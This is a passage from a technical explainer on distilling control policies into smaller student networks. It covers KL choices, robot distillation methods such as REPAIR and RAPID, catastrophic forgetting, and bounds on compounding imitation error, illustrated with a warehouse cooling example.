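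*VLA-OPD* (Zhong, Yan et al., 2026) compared the two KL losses on a simulated task in which a robot hits a block with a hammer. The teacher labelled states that the student had reached. Reverse KL improved the student steadily, whereas forward KL cut its success rate by more than 50% early in training. A third loss, which used only the teacher's most likely action, finished lowest. The paper's explanation is that an untrained student reaches states unfamiliar to the teacher, where the teacher spreads its probability over many actions, and forward KL makes the student copy that spread. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one task in one simulator. Across four other groups of simulated tasks, reverse KL raised the student's average success rate from 48.9% to 87.4%, compared with 93.9% for the teacher.

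### What theory guarantees for reverse KL

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, studied how close a student can get to its teacher from a limited number of runs. Distillation of language models prompted their work, but the mathematics covers any sequence of decisions with discrete states. They measure the total reverse KL over a run of $H$ steps, with the student in control:

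$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h) \,\|\, \eta(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\right]$$

Their algorithm picks a student $\hat{\pi}$ from $N$ candidates after $T$ runs. In each run it puts a candidate in control and sees the teacher's full set of action probabilities at every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat{\pi}) \le C\,B\left(L^{*} + \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{T}\right)$$

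where $L^{*}$ is the divergence of the best candidate and $C$ is a fixed constant. More runs shrink the second term, but the first remains if no candidate can match the teacher. The number $B$ describes how unevenly the divergence is spread across runs, and it is large when a few rare runs go very wrong. It can also grow with the length of a run. If the divergence at the warehouse never exceeds 0.1 in any minute, $B$ could be as high as 144 for a day of 1,440 minutes. Even with unlimited data, the bound would then allow the chosen student a divergence of 144 times the best candidate's, multiplied by $C$. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same data efficiency can avoid a factor of this order in the worst case.

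Common losses for on-policy distillation do not earn this guarantee, because they judge every candidate on states that earlier students reached. Imagine a poor student that lets the warehouse get warm, so its runs are full of warm-air states. A better student might copy the teacher badly in those states but almost never reach them. Averaged over the poor student's runs, the better one looks worse, and training keeps the poor one. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this happens with constant probability, even after many runs. Their algorithm corrects for it by multiplying each error by

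$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P^{\pi}(\xi_h)}{P^{\pi_t}(\xi_h)}\right\}$$

where $\xi_h$ is the run so far, $\pi_t$ is the student that produced it and $\pi$ is the candidate under evaluation. A mistake counts for little if the candidate would rarely have reached that point. The algorithm also caps the total error from one run at 1, so that a single bad run cannot dominate.

If the student receives only the teacher's probability for the action the student took, the data it needs can grow almost in proportion to the number of possible actions. Zhong and colleagues train on that single probability. Engineers who own the teacher can usually compute its probabilities for all the actions.

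Liu and colleagues show that runs generated by the teacher can give an equally good bound, so the student need not be run. But all their bounds assume that the teacher has some chance of producing any run the student might. This assumption fails if the teacher always outputs one exact valve opening, because any student that sometimes chooses another has infinite reverse KL, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The algorithm also keeps a separate weight for every candidate, which is impractical for neural networks, and the researchers did not test it in experiments. The bound limits only the student's distance from a fixed teacher, so it offers no protection if the retrained teacher is wrong about the plant.

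### When copying recorded actions fails: REPAIR

Robot experiments provide more direct evidence about which actions and states to copy. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked with a VLA that controlled two robot arms. It could do most of a long task but failed in short phases that needed precision, such as pushing a peg into a socket. For each such phase, the researchers trained a small specialist network by reinforcement learning on the real robot, with some human interventions. These specialists are the teachers. Since they are much smaller than the student, distillation here serves to combine all the skills in one network rather than to compress a model, and the robot no longer has to switch between controllers.

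In a preliminary test, the VLA succeeded in 100% of runs when a specialist took over for the insertion, but the arm jittered. The researchers then trained the VLA to copy the actions from 10 specialist runs. Success fell to 60% (18 of 30 runs), and the VLA reproduced the jitter. A recording holds only one action for each state, including any random variation in the specialist's output, and ten runs are too few for the VLA to average out that variation. The VLA also reached states outside the recordings, where it had few examples of how to recover.

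Their method, REPAIR, replaces the recorded action with a fresh set of weighted ones. At each state in a critical phase, the specialist proposes eight actions $a_1, \dots, a_8$, each a one-second sequence of ten commands. The specialist's critic gives each a score $q_i = Q(s, a_i)$, and the scores become weights:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{q_i - \bar{q}}{\max(\sigma_q, \epsilon)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\hat{A}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\hat{A}_j/\tau)}$$

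Here $\bar{q}$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores, $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The student minimises

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\, L_{\text{FM}}(s, a_i)$$

where $L_{\text{FM}}$ is the flow-matching loss. A flow-matching network generates an action by starting from random numbers and moving them in small steps towards an action, and the loss is the squared error in those movements. Since the starting numbers vary, the network can produce several distinct actions for one state instead of their average.

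The weights strongly favour the best-scoring action. With three candidates scored 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, the first receives 99% of the weight. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.900, 0.898 and 0.890 would give the same weights unless $\epsilon$ were large enough to matter. A tiny difference in the critic's estimates can therefore determine which action the student copies, so the method depends heavily on an accurate critic.

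Training has two stages. The offline stage uses states from 10 runs in which the specialists took over for the critical phases. In the on-policy stage, the student controls the robot throughout another 10 runs, and the specialists only label the critical states it reaches. The critics stay fixed in the first stage and continue training in the second. Outside the critical phases, the student trains on the VLA's recorded actions to preserve its existing abilities.

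The researchers tested each method 30 times on six real-robot tasks. All methods started from the same number of human demonstrations, and all except plain fine-tuning then had 50 more runs for training. REPAIR used 30 of its 50 to train the specialists. EXPO-FT trains a small network to correct the VLA's actions, and ConRFT applies reinforcement learning to the VLA directly. HG-DAgger, which also appeared in the AGIBOT comparison, imitates human corrections.

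| Method | Stick | One-arm peg | Two-arm peg | Bagging | Clearing table | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 30.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| EXPO-FT | 80.0% | 93.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConRFT | 93.3% | 100% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 100% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Specialists take over | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
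| REPAIR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10% on a given task, so these results do not establish that the student is as reliable as its teachers. They do show a large advantage over the other training methods on the four longer tasks. REPAIR's motion was also smoother than the specialists'. Its average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 29.8% to 67.5% lower, although this comparison covers only successful runs.

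The next experiment isolated the choice of actions, using the offline stage of the two-arm peg task. Copying the recorded actions gave 60.0% success, and copying one fresh action per state gave 66.7%. Copying eight fresh actions with equal weights gave 76.7%, and using the critic's weights instead raised this to 90.0%. That last increase is four runs out of 30, which could be chance, but the overall gain of nine runs is less likely to be.

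Another test varied whether the training states came from the specialist's runs or the student's. With 20 specialist runs and no student runs, success was 90.0% on the two-arm peg task and 80.0% on clearing the table. Replacing half of those runs with the student's own raised success to 100% on both. Even 50 specialist runs gave only 90.0% on the table task. *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulation, where the advantage of letting the student generate the data was clearest on long tasks.

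When Jiang and colleagues froze the critic or gave all eight actions equal weight, the student began well but gradually got worse with more on-policy training. Only the version whose critic kept learning rose to 100% and stayed there. They have not directly checked whether the critic ranks actions correctly in the student's states. People also had to mark where each critical phase began and ended. REPAIR covers only one round of retraining and distillation on laboratory hardware, and it does not include a gate.

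### Collecting data near the student's own mistakes

*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Probe, Learn, Distill, a method that keeps ordinary copying but changes how the recordings begin. It freezes a general VLA and trains a small specialist for each task. The specialist outputs a correction $a_\delta$ to the VLA's action $a_b$, so the robot executes $a_b + a_\delta$. Limiting the correction's size keeps early exploration close to what the VLA already does.

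To collect training data, the researchers let the VLA run alone for a random number of steps and then switch on the specialist. The recordings therefore show the specialist recovering from situations the VLA gets into. The researchers then train the VLA on the successful recordings with standard imitation learning.

On three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, this raised the average success of one VLA from 93.4% to 97.2% and of another from 91.8% to 99.2%. On four tasks in a second simulator, a third model improved from 71.8% to 96.6%. A real-robot test best isolates the effect of the recordings. The researchers trained the same VLA separately on 200 runs from each of three sources and tested each version 30 times on picking up a cube. It succeeded 30 times with Probe, Learn, Distill data, 16 times with data from specialists trained without the VLA's guidance, and 10 times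 with human demonstrations. In a typical failure, the robot pushed the cube into a corner and the gripper jammed, a situation that neither of the weaker datasets contained. All three versions succeeded every time in 30 attempts at inserting a peg, so the starting states mattered only where the VLA tended to leave the usual path.

Letting the VLA run longer before the switch improved the trained policy until the maximum length of the random starting phase reached 60% of a run, after which performance fell. Training on the VLA's own successful runs, with no specialist, gave 48.8% success across 90 simulated tasks, compared with 87.1% for Probe, Learn, Distill data and 81.5% for human data. This comparison is relevant to controllers that learn from their own logs. For ten longer tasks, however, human demonstrations were still the better source of data.

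Jiang and colleagues' failure with copied actions does not contradict these results. They used 10 recordings, while Xiao and colleagues used 200, and Jiang's recordings did not start from random points in the VLA's own runs.

*RLDG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, tested on real robots, that also trains a general policy on recordings from specialists, but its specialists control the robot from the start of their part of the task. The method needed far less data than training on human demonstrations. For one type of connector, 45 specialist runs were enough for perfect insertion, compared with 300 human ones. Keeping the states from human demonstrations and replacing only the actions with the specialist's recovered most of the gain, so in that test the quality of the actions mattered more than the choice of states. The cube experiment suggests the opposite, probably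 because its failures came from states missing from the data. Training RLDG's specialists for speed also had a side effect on the students. The specialist released objects as soon as they cleared the edge of a bowl, and the less precise student sometimes let go too early.

### Shrinking the network for fast hardware

The student in these robot projects is a large model, but Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, distilled a policy into a very small one. An inverter turns direct current into alternating current, and theirs needed a new control action every 100 microseconds. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in simulation and distilled it into two students.

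Most of the teacher's data came from steady operation, so an ordinary squared error would mainly measure how well the student copied the teacher under those conditions. The researchers therefore multiplied a sample's loss by 10 whenever the voltage error was changing quickly. They also penalized student actions that would increase a measure of the circuit's instability. The warehouse data has the same imbalance. If conditions change quickly in 2% of the minutes, a tenfold weight gives those minutes about 17% of the total weight.

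The table gives the results for a sudden change of load. The times are estimates for a standard signal-processing chip, and the errors come from simulation. PI is a conventional controller with fixed gains.

| Controller | Parameters | Estimated time per action | Steady voltage error | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 13,442 | 33.0 µs | 0.05 V | 0.84% |
| Larger student | 2,687 | 6.5 µs | 0.06 V | 0.91% |
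| Smaller student | 487 | 1.1 µs | 0.49 V | 0.97% |
| PI | – | – | 0.01 V | 2.11% |

The larger student performed almost as well as the teacher. The smaller one kept the fast response but had about ten times the teacher's steady-state error, as one might expect from a loss that emphasises sudden changes. Both students had less than half the overshoot of the PI controller, but the PI controller held the steady voltage more accurately than any of the networks.

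The researchers also ran both students on a kilowatt-scale inverter, where the larger averaged 1.215 microseconds per control cycle and the smaller 1.206, so the extra compression saved almost no time. The gap might be wider on a cheap control chip, which is less powerful than their laboratory equipment. Yet even the teacher's estimated 33 microseconds would fit within the 100 available if the chip had little else to do. Both students had less voltage distortion than PI on the hardware, but their steady error was about two to three times PI's in most tests. The researchers did not run the teacher on the hardware, so these measurements cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of differences between simulation and reality.

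For the warehouse, engineers should choose the largest student that meets the time limit with some margin. They should measure its running time on the actual controller, because the number of parameters can be a poor guide to speed.

### How an update erases older skills

Each round, the engineers can start the new student from the deployed one's weights, which is quicker than training from scratch. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys older abilities, because a network uses many of the same weights in every state. If the January update trains only on cold days, it changes weights that also determine the valve opening in July, and the loss, computed only on those cold days, doesn't measure the damage.

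Zhu, Hong and colleagues measured this on real robots in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026). They trained a VLA on five one-arm tasks in turn, using human demonstrations instead of a teacher network, and scored each task from 0 to 100. After training on the fifth task, the average score was 31.4. The robot scored 85 on the fifth task, but 20 on the first and 0 on the second.

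The usual remedy is experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. Each task had 500 runs, but the researchers kept only about 100 old runs in total and took one training batch in five from them. The average score rose to 97.2. They also varied the number of stored runs and the share of batches drawn from them, and measured how much the scores on earlier tasks changed by the end.

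| Share of batches from old data | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| 5% | −21.1 |
| 10% | −8.75 |
| 20% | +1.50 |
| 50% | +8.68 |

At 50%, the policy retained its old skills best but learned new tasks less well. The amount of stored data mattered less. With about ten old runs instead of 100, the average change was still slightly positive, at +0.25. But when one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, the 20% setting no longer protected the two-arm skills, so the researchers had to raise the share to 30% and draw two-arm examples twice as often. A warehouse might likewise need to replay data from rare hot afternoons more often than those afternoons occur.

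Network size may also affect forgetting. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), large pretrained models forget much less than small policies trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues argue that the kind of simulated tests used for such findings understates forgetting, because the tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. If the difference in size holds for controllers, a small deployed student is more prone to forgetting than a large model.

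On-policy data may also reduce forgetting. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, imitating fixed recordings reduced success on some tasks outside the training set almost to zero, while on-policy distillation largely preserved it. This may be because correcting a student's own behaviour requires only small changes, which disturb fewer old skills. Xiao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their method's good results on unfamiliar tasks, but they have not tested it separately.

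With distillation, unlike with human demonstrations, engineers can either store old states and have the new teacher relabel them, or store the old student's actions along with the states. New labels pass on the teacher's improvements, but also any damage retraining has done to its summer behaviour. The old student's actions preserve behaviour that worked, along with its faults, and they go out of date when the plant changes.

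A simpler solution is possible when the student is very small. Zhu and colleagues consider that retraining a VLA from scratch on all past data every time takes too much compute, but a network of a few thousand parameters can train from scratch in each round on states from the whole year. It then has no old weights to overwrite, although it will still perform badly in any season missing from the stored states.

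## How errors grow when the student runs on its own

A student's small copying error can lead to an unfamiliar state, where its next error is larger, as in Fan and Obst's simulated air hockey. How much the errors grow depends on the length of the run, the plant and the source of the training states.

### Mistakes that grow with the square of the run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result. Take a run of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. The student's expected total cost then satisfies

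$$J(\pi) \le J(\eta) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the student and $\eta$ the teacher. Until its first mistake, the student stays in states the teacher would also have reached, so the chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most about $\epsilon$. After that it may be in states missing from the training data, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. Adding up the possibilities gives $\epsilon(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, or about $\epsilon T^2/2$, which is within the bound.

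A day at the warehouse has 1,440 steps. If the student differs from the teacher once in 10,000 decisions and each mistake loses one minute, it loses about one minute a week. The bound allows a loss of up to 207 minutes a day. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem that comes close to the bound. Each output depends on the one before, so a mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake reverses it. With the warehouse's figures, about 94 of the day's 1,440 outputs would be wrong.

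The square disappears under two conditions. The error rate $\epsilon$ must be small in the states that the student itself visits, and the teacher must be able to recover from a single mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\eta) + uT\epsilon$$

To see why, we can start with a run that the teacher controls throughout, then let the student control the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extension changes one action, in a state the student has reached, and the teacher finishes the run. The change lowers the return by at most $u$, and only when the two networks disagree, so all $T$ extensions together lower it by at most $uT\epsilon$.

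If one wrong valve opening loses at most 5 points before the teacher can undo it, the bound for the warehouse is 0.72 points a day. But if a wrong opening could freeze a pipe and stop the cooling until midnight, $u$ could be as high as 1,440, and the bound would be back at 207.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard way to make the error small in the student's own states. Ross and colleagues introduced it with these steps:

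1. The teacher controls the system while engineers record the states and its actions.
2. They train a student on the recordings.
3. The student controls the system, and the teacher labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken.
4. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

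In early iterations, the teacher can take some of the actions so that the data does not fill up with states only a poor student would reach.

The guarantee comes from online learning, which studies predictors that must commit to an answer before they see the next batch of data. Each new student must do the same, because the states it will visit are unknown until it runs. Averaged over many iterations, a learner that always fits all the data so far does nearly as well as the best single student in hindsight, whose loss is $\epsilon_N$. At least one student in the sequence must therefore do about that well on the states it visits. After a number of iterations roughly proportional to $uT$, that student's cost is at most $J(\eta) + uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant.

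The student with this guarantee may not be the last one trained, so the validation step matters. If the network is too small to represent the teacher, $\epsilon_N$ stays large however many iterations the engineers run. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, one with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally do not have. Taken literally, the theory would require over a thousand iterations for a one-day run, but Fan and Obst used only one iteration.

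DAgger also requires running a student before it has been approved, which for the warehouse should be done in a simulator. The monthly logs are a partial substitute because they contain states that the deployed student reached, and the new teacher can label them all. But the candidate student will visit somewhat different states, and errors can carry over from one month to the next.

### A deviation formula for continuous actions

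For a valve, the size of the gap between the teacher's and student's choices and the plant's response to that gap matter more than how often the two disagree. If the teacher chooses 50.0% and the student 50.1%, that counts as a disagreement, and the two will differ at least slightly in almost every minute. Then $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bounds above are useless.

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the state the student has reached after $t$ steps and the state the teacher would have reached from the same start. Suppose that under the teacher's control any such distance shrinks by a factor $r$ each step. Suppose also that a one-unit change in the action moves the next state by at most $b$, and that the student's action is within $h$ of the teacher's in every state the student visits. Then

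$$e_{t+1} \le r\,e_t + b\,h$$

Starting from $e_0 = 0$ and applying this repeatedly gives

$$e_t \le bh\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{t-1}) = bh\,\frac{1-r^t}{1-r} < \frac{bh}{1-r}$$

where the last step requires $r$ to be below 1. At the warehouse, let $r = 0.9$, let a change from fully closed to fully open move the air temperature by $b = 0.5$ degrees in a minute, and let the student stay within 2 percentage points of the teacher, so $h = 0.02$. The deviation stays below 0.1 degrees however long the run lasts. With $r = 1.1$, the limit on the deviation passes 11 degrees after 50 minutes.

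| $r$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The formula needs the gap $h$ in the student's states, but a test on recorded teacher data measures it in the teacher's. Suppose the gap is 0.02 there and widens by up to $k$ for each degree of deviation. The inequality becomes

$$e_{t+1} \le (r + bk)\,e_t + b\,h$$

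With $k = 0.4$, the growth factor rises from 0.9 to $0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.1$. This could happen if the teacher opens the valve further as the air warms and the student, trained almost entirely on steady temperatures, has learned the wrong response. Small errors can then grow without limit, even though the plant is the same and the student scores just as well on the teacher's data.

### Stable plants where copying still fails

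Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can happen even when the plant and the expert are both well behaved. Their stability condition is a general form of the deviation formula. For any two runs with states $x_t, x'_t$ and actions $u_t, u'_t$,

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

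with $\rho$ below 1, so the effect of any past difference fades. If the two runs start together and their actions never differ by more than $h$, the states stay within $Ch/(1-\rho)$ of each other. The condition holds both when the plant runs without feedback and when the expert controls it. The expert and the plant are also smooth and free of randomness. The learner receives a fixed number of perfect recordings but does not know the plant's dynamics, and can neither run the student nor ask the expert for more labels.

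Under these assumptions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which a student can copy the expert with a small error $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's own states. They consider learning algorithms that return a simple policy, meaning a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. For any such algorithm, at least one problem in the family gives an error of at least a constant times $1.05^H\epsilon_n$, up to a ceiling, when the student runs on its own for $H$ steps. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, because it restricts the kind of policy and not how the learner finds it.

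The proof uses two plants that look identical in the recordings. Each has two state variables, and the relevant recordings show the expert responding only to the second. In one version, a deviation in the first variable is multiplied each step by $1.2 + a$ in plant A and by $-0.95 + a$ in plant B, where $a$ is the strength of the student's response. The expert for plant A uses $a = -1.2$ and the expert for plant B uses $a = 0.95$, so each removes a deviation in one step. The student cannot tell which plant it is controlling. If it copies expert A in plant B, deviations more than double each step. Even with the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, deviations grow by 7.5% a step in both plants, or about 37-fold in 50 steps.

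Without control, both plants would settle. Plant A would do so because its second variable damps the first, but the expert's recorded actions cancel that damping, and a student that copies them cancels it too.

If the plant may be unstable without control and has enough state variables, the error can double every step, whatever kind of policy the learner returns. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they do not show that a particular cooling system behaves this way. They also exclude checking that the student keeps the plant stable and having the teacher label the student's states, both of which the warehouse's engineers may be able to do with a good simulator.

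In the experiments on the constructed plant, the student's error on held-out expert data fell as training went on, but the student performed worse in operation. Random actions outperformed every learned policy. A gate that measured only copying error on the teacher's data would have scored the worse students higher.

### Action chunks and added noise

An action chunk is a sequence of actions that a policy chooses all at once and carries out without using new measurements. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent the error from growing exponentially if the plant is stable without feedback. The error in operation is then at most a constant times the copying error, however long the run.

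During a chunk, the student cannot react badly to a deviation, and the plant's own stability shrinks it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a bad reaction at the start of a chunk can triple a deviation and that the plant shrinks deviations by 10% a step. A chunk of 11 steps then leaves the deviation slightly smaller than it began, since $3 \times 0.9^{11}$ is about 0.94. If the reaction could multiply the deviation by ten, the chunk would need 22 steps. The required length therefore grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a bad reaction multiplies the deviation. The student must carry out the whole chunk, because predicting 11 actions and using only the first leaves the feedback unchanged.

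Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller tracks the policy's target positions. In the warehouse, 11 minutes without a measurement could be too long if somebody opens a loading door.

For plants that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues change the training data instead. While the teacher runs, they add random noise to the action the plant receives but record the action the teacher intended. The noise pushes the system in the directions that mistakes would, so the recordings show how the teacher recovers. The student trains on both noisy and ordinary runs, because the noise also shifts the average path and training on noisy runs alone would leave a permanent error. The proof requires a smooth plant, smooth policies and a teacher that keeps the plant stable.

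Unlike DAgger, this method collects data only once. With enough noise, it matched the more complicated iterative methods on one simulated robot. On a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger, which did worse when early students performed badly. At the warehouse, engineers could add the noise in a simulator at no risk, but adding it on the live plant would be a form of exploration and need the same precautions.

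Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks help robots mainly by compensating for the policy's short memory. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, but most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. If a demonstrator pauses before inserting a part, a policy trained to imitate them has no record of how long it has paused, and may wait forever. Executing a chunk makes the robot finish the movement.

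To test this, the researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks and varied how many actions each policy carried out between observations. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With demonstrations from scripted or trained experts that used only the observations available to the policy, success was highest at or near one action. When the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script for a furniture-assembly task, an intermediate number again worked best.

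They also tried to reduce compounding error directly on that task. Three rounds of corrections in states the student itself had reached barely changed the best chunk length. Adding data had a clear effect only when there were few demonstrations. Chunks of four actions worked best with 100 scripted demonstrations, but the advantage of chunks largely disappeared with 200 or more. Giving the policy a longer memory had a much larger effect. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a tight bag, increasing the memory from two frames to eight reduced the best chunk length from eight actions to two and raised the success rate.

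These results are consistent with the theorem, which describes the worst case. They suggest a different first remedy when the teacher uses information that the student lacks. In the earlier example, where the teacher infers an open loading door from the past hour's temperatures, engineers can give the student the same temperature history before they make it act without feedback.

### RAPID: a bound and a robot test

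*RAPID* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation, on-policy data and reinforcement learning on a real humanoid robot. The teacher is a large pretrained model that stays frozen, and reinforcement learning improves the student after distillation. In the update loop, by contrast, engineers first retrain the teacher with reinforcement learning and then distill it into the student.

Their bound separates the reasons a student may fall short of the best possible policy. With $R$ for expected total reward and $\pi^{\star}$ for the best policy,

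$$R(\pi^{\star}) - R(\pi) \le LT\big[\epsilon_{\text{fit}} + B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi}, q)\big] + \Delta_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions in a run, and $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the average gap between student and teacher actions in the training states, which have distribution $q$. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi}, q)$ is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the student's state distribution $d_{\pi}$ and $q$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. $B$ is the largest possible action gap, $L$ is the largest possible loss of reward per unit of action gap if the teacher finishes the run, and $\Delta_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's own shortfall.

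The proof first replaces the teacher's actions with the student's one step at a time, as in the linear bound above. This gives a bound of $LT$ times the average gap between their actions in the states the student visits. Taking the average over the training states instead adds at most $B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi}, q)$. Adding the teacher's shortfall relative to the best policy then bounds the student's shortfall.

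For example, suppose a run has 40 decisions and earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose also that $L = 0.05$, $B = 1$, $\epsilon_{\text{fit}} = 0.05$, the total variation distance is 0.2, and the teacher succeeds 40 percentage points less often than the best policy. The bound is then $2 \times (0.05 + 0.2) + 0.4 = 0.9$. If on-policy training reduces the distance to 0.05, the bound falls to 0.6. A perfect copy of the teacher would still have a shortfall of 0.4.

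Each training stage targets one of these terms. The numbers of runs are for the fruit-picking task.

| Stage | Runs | Source of the actions the student copies | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 20 | Teacher, in its own runs | Fitting error |
| On-policy distillation | 36 | Teacher, mostly in states the student reached | State mismatch |
| Refinement | 64 | Student and human operator, weighted by a critic | Teacher quality |

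In on-policy distillation, the student starts each run and the teacher takes over when a person signals that the student has failed. The teacher then labels the student's states, much as the specialists do in REPAIR's on-policy stage. The researchers also cover parts of each camera image and train the student to match the teacher's response to the covered image, which yields a second label without another run. The original teacher runs provide 30% of the loss so that the student keeps what it has already learned.

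During refinement, a person takes over to correct the robot when it goes wrong. Training follows implicit Q-learning, described earlier, except that the critic scores whole chunks of actions. The action before a takeover receives a penalty of 10 points, and each run ends with 10 points for success or −10 for failure. The recorded chunks come from both the student and the person.

The bound is more useful for organising the method than for certifying a controller. Song and colleagues do not measure $L$, $B$ or the distance between the distributions. Total variation also does not account for how close two states are. If one network always holds the air at exactly 4.0 degrees and the other at exactly 4.1, the distance is 1 because their states never coincide, even though the difference is harmless. The teacher is frozen, so $\Delta_{\text{teacher}}$ never changes. The formula also does not describe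 how refinement succeeds, which is by teaching the student to depart from the teacher.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks, after fine-tuning the teacher on demonstrations that differed from the test conditions. The cup-hanging demonstrations, for instance, used other types of cup. The researchers published success rates for the intermediate stages on two tasks.

| Policy | Picking fruit (27 trials) | Hanging a cup (20 trials) |
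|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 37.04% | 15.00% |
| Student after offline distillation | 25.93% | 15.00% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 59.26% | 25.00% |
| Student after refinement without the critic | 66.67% | 65.00% |
| Student after full refinement | 88.89% | 80.00% |

Success also rose from 20% to 90% on clearing trash and from 10% to 100% on sorting clothes. Average success over the four tasks rose from 20.51% for the teacher to 89.72% for the final student. Training took about an hour per task, not counting the teacher's fine-tuning, and the student needs 98.68% less computation per prediction. However, the student takes longer to complete the tasks. It took 13.0 seconds to pick fruit, compared with 7.3 for the teacher, partly because it tries again when the fruit slips.

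Distillation accounts for only part of the improvement. On the cup task, it added two successes in 20, and most of the later gain came from copying new runs and human corrections without a critic. Using the critic added six successes in 27 on the fruit task and three in 20 on the cup task, but either difference alone could be due to chance. Switching from offline to on-policy distillation added nine successes on the fruit task, which is better evidence that it helped to train the student in states it reached itself.

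Further tests removed or changed one part at a time:

- On a simulated bell-pressing task, on-policy distillation reached 34.0% success after 100 runs. Without teacher takeover it reached 27.0%, and with teacher runs alone 25.5%.
- In simulated pushing of a T-shaped block, the researchers divided 100 runs between teacher data and on-policy data. The block covered 54.1% of its target with teacher data alone, 22.5% with on-policy data alone and 64.9% with an 80–20 split.
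- Matching the teacher's response to covered images raised success on the bell task from 20.0% to 33.3%. Matching the networks' internal image features instead gave 11.7%.
- When the researchers skipped on-policy distillation and gave all 100 fruit-picking runs to reinforcement learning, success in the last nine runs averaged 55.56%, compared with 94.44% for the normal order. Each figure comes from only two training runs. The normal order also needed 20 human interventions instead of 52.5, although it had fewer reinforcement-learning runs in which to need them.

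The block-pushing result shows that before DAgger can help much, the student needs reasonable initial training on the teacher's own runs. Without it, the student mostly reaches useless states, where even correct labels do little good.

In the same simulated task, the researchers replaced the teacher with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose AI model that chose the pushes through a software tool. It covered 89.07% of the target. Its student covered 49.48% after offline distillation, 71.29% after on-policy distillation and 95.01% after refinement, in which an automatic planner supplied the corrections. A weaker teacher covered 29.24%, and its student covered 18.08% after distillation and 82.09% after refinement. Both students covered less than their teachers until they received corrections from another source. Neither teacher learned from its refined student, so distilling from the same teacher again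 would pull the student back towards that teacher's original mistakes.

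## How errors build up over repeated updates

Each update trains the teacher on data that the previous update's policy produced, so a small error can carry over into the new teacher and grow. A bound on the error from one update therefore does not hold for a year of monthly updates.

### How one update shapes the next

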